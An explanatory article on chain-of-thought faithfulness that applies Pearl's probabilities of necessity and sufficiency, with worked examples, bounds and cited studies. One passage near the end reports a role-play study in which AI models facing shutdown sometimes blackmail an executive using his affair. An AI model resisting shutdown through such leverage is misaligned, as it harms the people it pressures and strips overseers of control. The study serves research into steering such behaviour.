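# Necessity and sufficiency of written reasoning for a language model's answer

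## Written reasoning and the answer that follows it

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This tends to make answers to hard questions more accurate. The reasoning also appears to explain how the model reached its answer, though whether it does is disputed. Much of the dispute is about whether the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning, and whether the reasoning was enough to produce the answer. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, has a measure for each question, called the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency.

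Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24. The model writes "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", and then answers 408. Each of the two lines is a step, meaning a sentence or segment that a researcher can remove or replace. The arithmetic and the answer are both correct, but nobody can tell from the transcript whether the model would have answered 408 without the steps, or whether the steps alone would have yielded 408. This is because of how the model produces text.

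### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, runs it through its layers of calculation once (a "forward pass"), and puts out one more token. That token joins the end of the text, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

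where S₀ is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". There is usually some chance in the choice of each token, so the same question can get different steps, and sometimes a different answer, on another run.

When the model writes 408, it has only the question and both steps to work from. Working systems store intermediate results to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that a fresh run over the same text would reproduce them all. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board in each interval. Such a person would write down partial results. They might also do several sums in their head within one interval and write only the outcome, or use abbreviations that an outsider would misread. They write what they will need in the next interval, which may be a poor record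 of what they did in the last one. Similarly, the model needed some way of multiplying 17 by 20 to write "340", and the line does not show which one it used.

A language model can do only a limited amount of work in a single pass. Linch's *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (2026) describes the output of one pass as a snap answer, often a smart one, and written reasoning as a journal that lets the model carry work from one pass to the next. How much work fits into a pass varies greatly between models, and designers can increase it, which reduces how much the model has to write down. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (September 2026) reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model and would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique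 recurrent depth, which generally means running some of a network's layers repeatedly before producing a token.

### Two routes to the answer

The question stays in the text after the model has written its steps, so the model computes the answer from the question and the steps together. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, analysed this as a causal structure linking the question (which they call the instruction), the reasoning and the answer. In this structure, the question can affect the answer both directly and through the reasoning.

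Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, put the same structure into probabilities. With z for the question, x for the reasoning and y for the answer,

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z, x).

The first factor is the chance that the model writes these steps when it gets this question. The second is the chance that it then gives this answer, and it includes z because the question can also influence the answer directly. If the question influenced the answer only through the steps, the second factor would reduce to p(y | x), but nothing in an ordinary model guarantees this. After writing 340 and 68, the model may add them, work from 17 and 24 afresh, or recall the product, and the transcript would look the same in every case. The direct route and the route through the steps can also operate at once, each sufficient to produce 408 by itself, which philosophers call overdetermination.

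Wang and colleagues block the direct route from question to answer by preventing the answer's tokens from drawing on the question's tokens. But the model formed its internal representation of the steps with access to the question, so that representation can still hold information about the question that the written words do not express and a reader cannot see. They count this information as part of the reasoning route and test the visible words separately by altering them.

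### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argued that people's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness, because a person who knew the model's process well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

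A model's description of how it reached an answer can differ from how it computed that answer, even in simple addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, the researchers found features that act like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") working alongside features that do the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. This description was plausible but left out a good part of what happened. However, the model gave it on request, rather than writing it as reasoning before the answer.

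Whether an answer is correct is separate from whether the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes "17 × 4 = 58" and answers 398. Both the step and the answer are wrong, but the answer follows from the steps, and the reasoning may be faithful. Now suppose it writes "17 × 4 = 58" and answers 408. The answer is right, but the missing ten must have come from something other than the written step. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the true value, 13, without mentioning the change. A test that only counted correct answers would pass such reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured without answer keys, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

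Written reasoning can be faithful without reporting everything. Any explanation shorter than the process it explains leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues likewise ask for the causally important factors and how they relate, not for every internal computation. The two lines about 340 and 68 can be faithful without explaining how the model arrived at 340.

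### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

A language model writes its reasoning steps before its answer, but this order does not show that the steps cause the answer, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues observed in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Testing whether the steps matter requires changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

In an *intervention*, the researcher sets the reasoning to a chosen text, regardless of what the model would have written, and observes the answer. This method suits language models unusually well because the text is all that carries over from one pass to the next. If the researcher changes "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 58", the model continues from the altered text. The researcher can also ask the same question as often as needed, which a doctor testing a drug on a patient cannot do.

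Every intervention compares the model's actual reasoning with an alternative, called the *contrast*. Lanham and colleagues illustrated several contrasts with the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. They cut the reasoning short, put a mistake into it, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds reasoning taken from an unrelated task, to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any reasoning at all. Other researchers have the model write a new step to replace the old one.

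Whether an answer seems to have needed the written reasoning can depend on what the reasoning is compared with. Lanham and colleagues found that dots gave their model no gain in accuracy over an empty space, so the two comparisons gave much the same result for that model. Newer models differ. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models multiply four-digit numbers without reasoning, then repeat the task with the numbers from 1 to 100 written out before the answer. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 81.8%, although the counting carried no information about the problem. A claim that an answer needed the reasoning is therefore incomplete unless it states what the reasoning was compared with.

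A *forced answer* is the answer a model gives when the researcher stops its reasoning at a chosen point and makes it answer immediately. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) force an answer before the first sentence of reasoning and after every sentence, by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and then the opening words of an answer. The example of 17 × 24 would give three forced answers: one with no steps, one after "340" and one after "68". If all three are 408, the steps made no difference to what the model would have answered. In their tests of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. Forcing matters because a model that is merely asked for the answer alone may reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*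 (2026) therefore distinguishes such a request from a stricter condition, which opens the answer box for the model and allows at most 16 more tokens.

A *rollout* is a continuation, including any further reasoning, that the model generates freely from a given point. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) generate 100 rollouts with a given sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it, and compare the answers. Rollouts and forced answers can disagree. Without "17 × 20 = 340", a weak model forced to answer may well fail. If it can go on writing instead, it will probably write the line again and still reach 408. Bogdan and colleagues point out that forced answers can also miss the contribution of earlier steps. If the answer depends on a late sentence that the model always ends up writing, every forced answer before that sentence will be poor, whatever the earlier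 steps contributed.

### Would 408 have come anyway, and were the steps enough?

Whether a model would have answered 408 without the written steps depends on the model. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model got exactly half of a set of two-digit products right when it had to reply with the number alone. For a model like that, the two lines could easily determine whether the answer is right. Baherwani and colleagues found that, with no written reasoning, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of *four*-digit products right, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 got 33.2%. The two strongest models would almost certainly have got 17 × 24 right without the two lines. The same lines can therefore be necessary for one model and unnecessary for another, so the text alone can't show whether they were needed.

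It is less clear whether the steps alone would have produced 408, because "alone" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, a model that would otherwise have failed is given the steps along with the question. In the stricter sense, it is given the steps without the question. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses the stricter sense, measuring sufficiency by whether the question still affects the answer once the reasoning is given. By that standard, the steps in the example may not be sufficient, because they include 340 and 68 but no instruction to add them.

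A third line, "340 + 68 = 408", would fix this, but the model could then just copy the last number it sees. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, a rough measure of its size) followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. So when written steps lead a small model to its answer, the last line alone may be responsible.

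Written steps can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. A strong model asked for 17 × 24 will answer 408 with or without the steps, so they are sufficient but not necessary. A weaker model may fail without the steps and succeed only some of the time with them, because it makes mistakes adding 340 and 68. For that model, the steps are necessary but not sufficient. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) treat sufficiency and necessity as logically independent in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Steps can also be neither sufficient nor necessary. For example, a model that recalls the product could write "17 is a prime number" and "24 is even", and then answer 408.

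Necessity and sufficiency both matter to a person who relies on the reasoning. When they check the steps, they want to check what produced the answer. If the model would have answered 408 without the steps, the steps may be flawless and still reveal little about how it multiplies, and on the next problem its unwritten method could go wrong behind steps that look just as good. They also want the steps to lead to the answer. If they do not, something outside the written reasoning contributed, and in a medical or legal case that might be a bias in the training data or a hint in the prompt that the reasoning never mentions. Such reliance is fairly common. Barez and colleagues classed 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning as building a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning shows how the model works. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

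## The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency in causal inference

Courts sometimes have to decide from little more than statistics whether one event caused another. If a patient took a drug and died, the court must judge whether he would probably have lived without it. *Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that such a patient would have lived without the drug. It defines the probability of sufficiency as the probability that the drug would have killed someone who did not take it and lived. Both concepts also apply to a language model's written reasoning and its answer.

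### Three definitions

Pearl's definitions apply to a binary cause and a binary effect. Let x mean that the model writes its reasoning, and x′ that it answers without writing any. Let y mean that the answer is right, and y′ that it is wrong. Alternatively, y could stand for one particular answer, such as 408, whether or not it is correct. A subscript marks an intervention, so yₓ means that the answer would be right if a researcher made the model write its reasoning, and y′ₓ′ means that it would be wrong if the researcher made the model answer without writing any.

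The *probability of necessity* is

PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y).

In words: given that the model reasoned and answered correctly, PN is the probability that it would have answered wrongly without the reasoning. The *probability of sufficiency* is

PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′).

Given that the model did not reason and answered wrongly, PS is the probability that it would have answered correctly with the reasoning. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is

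PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′),

which is the probability, across all cases, that the answer would be right with the reasoning and wrong without it.

PS concerns only cases with no reasoning and no right answer. Pearl explains that to produce something is to bring it from absence to presence, so a case that already has a right answer can't show whether reasoning would produce one. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, write that PS assesses whether an active process can bring about the effect, while PN emphasises the absence of other processes that could have done so. Having another way to reach the answer therefore lowers PN even when the reasoning produced the answer. The ordinary but-for test has the same problem.

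PN and PS can differ widely. In one of Pearl's examples, someone shoots a person from 1,000 metres away and kills them. PS is low because shots from that distance rarely hit, but PN is high because the victim would almost certainly have lived if nobody had fired. Pearl also proved that each measure is unaffected by a certain kind of interference. A software fault that wiped out one answer in ten at random would not change PN, which concerns only answers that came through. PS would likewise be unaffected if the model sometimes got the right answer by an unrelated lucky guess, because PS concerns only cases where no such luck occurred.

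A simple identity connects the three quantities:

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS.

To see why, take all the cases where the answer would be right with the reasoning and wrong without it. The first term covers the cases where the model did reason and so answered correctly. The second covers those where it did not reason and so answered wrongly.

### Necessity and sufficiency in logic

In logic, X is sufficient for Y if X implies Y, and necessary for Y if Y implies X. A single exception refutes either claim, whereas PN and PS can take any value from 0 to 1. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, illustrate the difference with the whole numbers from 1 to 400. Divisibility by 3 is logically necessary for divisibility by 6 but not sufficient, since 9 is not divisible by 6. PN is 1, because a number divisible by 6 would stop being so if it were not divisible by 3. PS is the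 share of numbers not divisible by 3 that would become divisible by 6 if divisibility by 3 were added. It is 0.5, because about half of these numbers are even.

Logical implication also doesn't distinguish a cause from a regularity. If a model always writes out its reasoning, "a right answer implies reasoning" is true of all its transcripts. In that sense the reasoning is necessary, even if the model would have got every question right without it. According to Pearl, purely logical accounts are weak because they can't distinguish statements about stable mechanisms from statements about passing patterns. His definitions avoid this problem because they refer to what would happen under an intervention.

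### Four ways a question can respond

Suppose that a model gets 90 of 100 questions right with reasoning and 60 right without it. Assume that each question always gets the same answer under the same condition, although real models' outputs are partly random. Every question then belongs to one of four response types. The model gets it right either way, right only with reasoning, right only without reasoning, or never right. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls the questions that the model gets right only with reasoning "responders", and the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is their share of all questions.

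The two scores do not determine how many questions belong to each type. The 90 right answers with reasoning include both the questions that the model gets right either way and those it gets right only with reasoning. The 60 right answers without reasoning include both the questions it gets right either way and those it gets right only without reasoning. An experiment that tries each question under just one condition yields only these totals, or margins, and so does a benchmark that publishes only the two scores. At least two mixtures fit them:

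| Response type | Answer with reasoning | Answer without reasoning | Reasoning spoils no answers | Reasoning spoils ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right either way | right | right | 60 | 50 |
| Right only with reasoning | right | wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Right only without reasoning | wrong | right | 0 | 10 |
| Never right | wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 |

In both mixtures the model scores 90 with reasoning and 60 without. But in one the reasoning corrects 30 answers and makes none wrong, while in the other it corrects 40 and makes 10 wrong.

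Pearl gives a more extreme example. You bet on a fair coin and win a dollar if you guess correctly. If you bet heads and win, your bet was certainly necessary, because tails would have lost, so PN is 1. Now suppose that a bookie watches the coin and pays out on heads, whatever you bet. Your bet makes no difference, so PN is 0. In both games you win half the time whether you bet heads or tails, so you can't tell the games apart from an experiment that records only bets and winnings, and you have to know how the payout works.

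### From two scores to a range

The two scores limit PNS to a range. Let s be the number of questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. The reasoning raises the score by 30, so it helps on 30 + s questions. Since the model gets only 10 questions wrong with reasoning, s can't exceed 10. So the reasoning helps on between 30 and 40 questions, and PNS is between 0.30 and 0.40.

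Tian and Pearl's general formula for an experiment is

max[0, P(yₓ) − P(yₓ′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(yₓ), P(y′ₓ′)].

The lower bound is the gain in accuracy, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. It would be zero if there were no gain. The upper bound is 0.40, the smaller of the share right with reasoning (0.90) and the share wrong without it (0.40). A question that the model gets right only with reasoning belongs to both groups, so there can't be more such questions than the smaller group holds. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that they can't be narrowed without more data or assumptions.

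PN and PS require one more piece of information: which questions got the reasoning. Suppose the researcher decides by tossing a coin, or in any other way that is independent of the question's response type. The questions with reasoning are then a fair sample of all the questions, and so are those without it. Tian and Pearl call this condition strong exogeneity, and under it

PN = PNS / P(y | x) and PS = PNS / P(y′ | x′).

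The model answers 90 questions correctly with reasoning, and between 30 and 40 of them needed it, so PN is between 0.33 and 0.44. More than half of those 90 would therefore have been correct without reasoning. The model answers 40 questions incorrectly when it doesn't reason, and reasoning would correct between 30 and 40 of them, so PS is between 0.75 and 1.

The identity gives the same result. If half the questions get reasoning, the model reasons and answers correctly on 45% of questions, and neither reasons nor answers correctly on 20%. The lower bound is then 0.45 × 0.33 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the upper bound is 0.45 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.40.

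Courts have often used a related rule, attributing harm to an exposure if the rate of harm among exposed people is more than twice the rate among unexposed people. When exposure is independent of response type, PN is at least 1 minus the inverse of the ratio of these rates, so a ratio above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5, or "more probable than not". In the example, the ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, so PN is at least one third. Its upper bound is 0.44, which is still below the courts' standard.

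These ranges are calculated as if the two scores were exact, which they rarely are. The score without reasoning depends on whether the researcher requests a direct answer or forces one. For Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on competition mathematics, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* reports that reasoning added 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. Since the gain is the lower bound on PNS, that bound could be 0.027 or 0.160 for the same model and questions.

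If the questions are a sample from a larger set, a small sample adds further uncertainty. Li, Mao and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), calculated how many cases are enough for a margin of error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. A single score needs 385 cases, and a difference between two scores needs 1,537. For a difference measured with 100 questions, their worst-case formula gives a margin of about 0.20, twice the width of the range from 0.30 to 0.40.

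Knowing more about the questions can narrow the range. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) discusses a method that groups cases by features measured before the treatment, computes the bounds within each group, and then averages the bounds across groups. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions are long multiplications, and that the model gets 10 of these right with reasoning and none without. It gets all of the other 80 right with reasoning and 60 of them right without. The totals are still 90 right with reasoning and 60 without. The reasoning can't have spoiled any of the multiplications, because the model never gets them right without it, or any of the other questions, because the model always gets those right with it. So s is zero and PNS is exactly 0.30.

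### When the model chooses whether to reason

Transcripts from ordinary use are a weaker source of evidence than an experiment, because nobody has assigned the reasoning. From transcripts alone, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

0 ≤ PNS ≤ P(x, y) + P(x′, y′),

and there is no limit on PN or PS other than 0 and 1. If a model always reasons and gets 90% of its answers right, for example, its transcripts show only that PNS is somewhere between 0 and 0.90.

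A model that decides for itself when to reason may do so mainly on hard questions. The questions it reasons on are then not a representative sample, and the PN range of 0.33 to 0.44 no longer applies to them. Suppose the same model chooses to reason on 40 of the 100 questions and gets 30 of them right, and answers the other 60 directly and gets them all right. The experiment showed that it can answer only 60 questions correctly without reasoning, so these must be the 60 it answered directly. It would have failed on the other 40 without reasoning, so all 30 right answers it reached by reasoning needed that reasoning, and PN is 1.

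Tian and Pearl make the same kind of inference about the drug, with invented figures. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who received the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 who did not. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who declined it. The trial shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug, which is 28 of the 2,000 who chose for themselves. The 28 deaths among those who declined the drug account for all of these, so both of the patients who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. PN is therefore 1, which neither set of figures establishes by itself. The trial alone might suggest that the drug was to blame for only one in eight deaths among people who took it.

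### Monotonicity

Researchers often get rid of the range altogether by assuming *monotonicity*, which here means that reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In terms of response types, no question is right only without reasoning. In the example s is then zero, the reasoning helps on exactly 30 questions, and

PNS = P(yₓ) − P(yₓ′) = 0.30.

PN becomes 0.33 and PS becomes 0.75. All three probabilities are at the lower end of their ranges, because for every answer the reasoning spoiled, it would have had to help one more to keep the gain at 30.

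Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". Pearl applies it to data on children in southern Utah, where fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada had spread. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If radiation never prevents a death from leukaemia, and exposure was independent of response type, then PN is about 0.375 and PS is about 1.6 in 10,000. Pearl notes that the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland questioned the no-prevention assumption because doctors use radiation to treat cancer.

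Monotonicity can't be tested in general, according to Pearl, but some results rule it out. If accuracy falls when a model reasons, the reasoning must have spoiled some answers that would have been correct without it. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle individual characters in text, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it when the prompt included one example. So reasoning spoiled at least 8% of the answers, though *SyntaxBench* suggests that inconsistent formatting was part of the problem. A rise in accuracy does not confirm monotonicity. In the table above, accuracy rises by 30 points even though the reasoning spoils ten answers.

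Researchers can get more direct evidence by asking a model the same question with and without reasoning. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thinking in a Crowd*, using 6,828 school science questions and two models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got 85.31% of the questions right either way, 10.91% right only with reasoning, 1.05% right only without it, and 2.72% wrong both times. For Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, the shares were 62.60%, 20.45%, 7.50% and 9.45%. Where a model was right only without reasoning, Zhao and colleagues found that its reasoning sometimes focused on a minor detail, applied a rule too broadly, or reached the right conclusion before the model gave a different answer.

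For Hunyuan-7B, assuming monotonicity would lead to serious underestimates. Its accuracy rose by about 13 points with reasoning, so under monotonicity PNS would be 0.13, PN 0.16 and PS 0.43, whereas the paired answers give 0.20, 0.25 and 0.68. For Qwen3-8B, the assumption makes little difference, since PNS would be 0.10 under monotonicity and is 0.11 from the paired answers. Some of the answers that reasoning appears to have spoiled may be chance differences between two runs, which would make the paired figures too high.

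A model can also reach the right answer partway through its reasoning and then abandon it. In this case, the final answer is compared with an answer forced at that point, rather than with an answer given without reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls this "harmful overthinking" and defines it as a violation of monotonicity. The paper reports forcing an answer at every line break in the reasoning of several models that work with images. On average, the models reached a right answer and then ended on a wrong one in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended questions.

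These rates probably overstate how often continued reasoning does harm. A model that has to answer at every line break has many chances to be right by luck, and one lucky answer is enough to count. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, where they found the lower rate. But Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the count from 5 to 7 in 240 chains of reasoning.

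To depend less on a single run, Zhou and colleagues also measured the harm by letting a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, continue four times from each of 379 places where it had the right answer to a mathematics problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of these places, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

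If reasoning spoiled right answers at that rate in the 100-question example, the model would lose about two of the 60 it gets right without reasoning. PNS would then be about 0.32, PN about 0.36 and PS about 0.80, all close to their values under monotonicity. Hunyuan-7B lost more, about 11% of the answers it got right without reasoning. At that rate, the model in the example would lose six of the 60, and PNS would be about 0.36, PN 0.40 and PS 0.90.

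## Applying the probabilities to a language model

In the 100-question example, each question was one case, the entire written reasoning was the cause, and a right answer was the outcome. A researcher could define all three differently, and PN and PS would change. The researcher must also choose what to replace the reasoning with and, if only one step changes, whether to keep the steps after it.

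### Cases, causes and outcomes

PN is a share of cases, so it depends on what a case is. If each question is a case, a PN of 0.33 means that a third of the model's right answers on that set of questions needed the reasoning. A researcher can instead take one question, such as 17 × 24, and treat each run of the model as a case. PN is then the share of right answers to that question that needed the reasoning. At the narrowest, someone has a single transcript that ends in 408 and wants to know whether that answer needed those steps. A PN of 0.33 over a benchmark is little help here, because it could come from a few questions on which the answer needed the reasoning and many on which it did not.

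*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single transcript is a poor basis for causal claims because the same prompt could have led to many other chains of reasoning. It recommends studying the distribution of chains by sampling repeatedly from chosen points.

The cause can be the whole chain or one step, and the two choices can give opposite results. For example, a model that can restore any one missing step may need the chain as a whole but no particular step. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes the two levels by defining PS for the chain and PN for the step.

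The outcome can be either the correct answer or whatever answer the model gives. Suppose the model writes "17 × 4 = 58" and answers 398, but would have answered 418 without the steps. Both answers are wrong, so the steps changed the answer but not its correctness. PN for the correct answer covers only runs in which the model answered correctly, so it excludes this one. If the outcome is "the model answers 398", the steps were necessary.

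Someone asking whether reasoning improves performance would naturally use the correct answer as the outcome. Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its answer, whether right or wrong, so the outcome should be the model's own answer when measuring it. The two choices can give very different results on hard questions. For example, a model might, without reasoning, give one wrong answer half the time and a different wrong answer the other half, while a faulty reasoning step makes it give the first one every time. Its accuracy is zero in both conditions, so PNS for the correct answer is 0, but PNS for the first wrong answer is 0.5.

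Bogdan and colleagues compare the whole distribution of final answers with and without a sentence, rather than choosing one answer as the outcome. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It can therefore detect a shift from one wrong answer to another. However, it has no sign, so a large value could mean that the sentence made the model's actual answer either more or less likely.

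### What takes the place of the steps

Suppose a model always answers 408 after writing "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". Because it never fails with the steps, PN is simply the chance that it fails under the contrast. With invented figures:

| In place of the two lines | Chance of still answering 408 | PN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model must answer at once | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The numbers from 1 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
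| The same lines, but with "17 × 4 = 58" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A fresh attempt at the steps | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each of the four values is correct for its own contrast. The 0.70 measures how much the model needed to write anything. The 0.50 measures how much it needed the content of the lines, beyond the extra passes that any text allows. The 0.90 measures how closely the answer follows the second line. The 0.05 measures how much the model needed these particular steps, given that it could have written others.

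A planted error can make steps look necessary when the model doesn't need them, because it adds a misleading line as well as removing the correct one. A strong model might answer 408 every time with no steps, yet copy the mistake when its reasoning contains "58". PN would then be 0 when the comparison is no steps and 1 when it is the planted error. A model might also notice the error and correct it, which would make PN low even if the model normally relies on the correct line.

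The contrasts sometimes agree. Lanham and colleagues got largely the same results from cutting the reasoning short as from adding mistakes to it. In both tests, their model's answers depended most on its reasoning for the same two sets of questions, AQuA and LogiQA. The choice of a standard contrast still depends partly on what the reader of the reasoning wants to know.

When the contrast changes only one step, the researcher must either keep the later steps or have the model write them again. Suppose the model went on to write "340 + 68 = 408", and the researcher changes the second line to "17 × 4 = 58". If the third line stays, the model can copy 408 from it, and the second line looks unnecessary. If the model writes the rest again, it may well put "340 + 58 = 398", and the second line looks necessary. Keeping the later steps measures only the line's direct influence on the answer, while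 regenerating them also includes its influence through those steps.

A third option is to drop the later steps and force an answer. Bogdan and colleagues compared this with regeneration on ten hard mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Sentences that carried out calculations shifted the answer most when it was forced, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt and turned back had the most influence under regeneration. This is probably because a plan often determines the later calculations, and forcing an answer leaves out that effect.

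A model that regenerates its steps may restore the missing one, so Bogdan and colleagues count only rollouts in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. Macar and colleagues found that the missing content often reappears later in the reasoning, and they also compute a stricter measure from rollouts in which it never reappears.

### Text the model would not have written

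Macar and colleagues object to contrasts that researchers write by hand. They call an intervention *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if it would not have. For example, "17 × 4 = 58" is off-policy for any model good at arithmetic.

Macar and colleagues tested the difference in role-play scenarios. In one, a company is about to shut down its AI assistant, which can read emails that reveal an executive's affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many continuations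 from the model at the same point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely.

The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. But they shifted the model's plan almost as often, in 64.7% of cases compared with 67.4%. So the model usually responded to the handwritten sentences, but often overwrote them later.

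A handwritten sentence would have the same effect as a sampled one with the same words, because the model continues from the text alone. But researchers tend to write sentences that don't fit. If the model ignores such a sentence, its answer stays the same, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the original step was unnecessary. Sampling the replacement from the model avoids this problem but takes considerable computing, and it isn't always possible. For example, if a model writes "17 × 4 = 68" in practically every run, sampling provides no wrong version of the line for comparison.

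### Taking chance out

Even after these choices are made, the model's output can vary randomly. A researcher can remove this randomness by making the model always pick the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. The same text then always leads to the same continuation, so running 17 × 24 once with the steps and once under the contrast gives both of the answers that the definition of PN refers to. After doing this for every question in a set, the researcher can find PN for the set by counting.

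The result applies only when the model uses greedy decoding. Most systems pick tokens partly at random, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models perform worse when they pick tokens deterministically.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate small differences in probability and hide large ones. Suppose the answer is a single token and only one wrong answer competes with 408. If the probability of 408 is 0.51 with the steps and 0.49 without them, greedy decoding gives 408 only with the steps, so PN is 1. If the probability is 0.99 with the steps and 0.51 without them, greedy decoding gives 408 either way, so PN is 0, even though the steps raise the probability by 0.48 rather than 0.02.

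### Pairing the random draws

When the model samples its output, it might answer a question correctly in 90% of runs with reasoning and 60% of runs without. PN depends on what would have happened without reasoning in the runs that succeeded with it. But a new run without reasoning uses new random draws, so it is not the counterfactual version of any earlier run. The researcher has to decide which runs with reasoning to pair with which runs without it.

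Imagine that each run has a luck number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that low numbers are lucky. With reasoning, the model succeeds if its number is below 0.9. There are at least three ways to pair this run with one that has no reasoning:

- *Shared order.* The same number decides both runs, and without reasoning the model succeeds if it is below 0.6. The reasoning makes the difference for numbers between 0.6 and 0.9, so PNS is 0.30.
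- *Independent.* The run without reasoning gets a new number. The model succeeds with reasoning and fails without it in 0.9 × 0.4 of the pairs, so PNS is 0.36.
- *Opposed.* The luck is reversed, so that without reasoning the model succeeds only if the number is above 0.4. The reasoning makes the difference for all numbers below 0.4, so PNS is 0.40.

| Pairing | Right either way | Right only with reasoning (PNS) | Right only without reasoning | Never right | PN | PS |
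|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared order | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Independent | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Opposed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |

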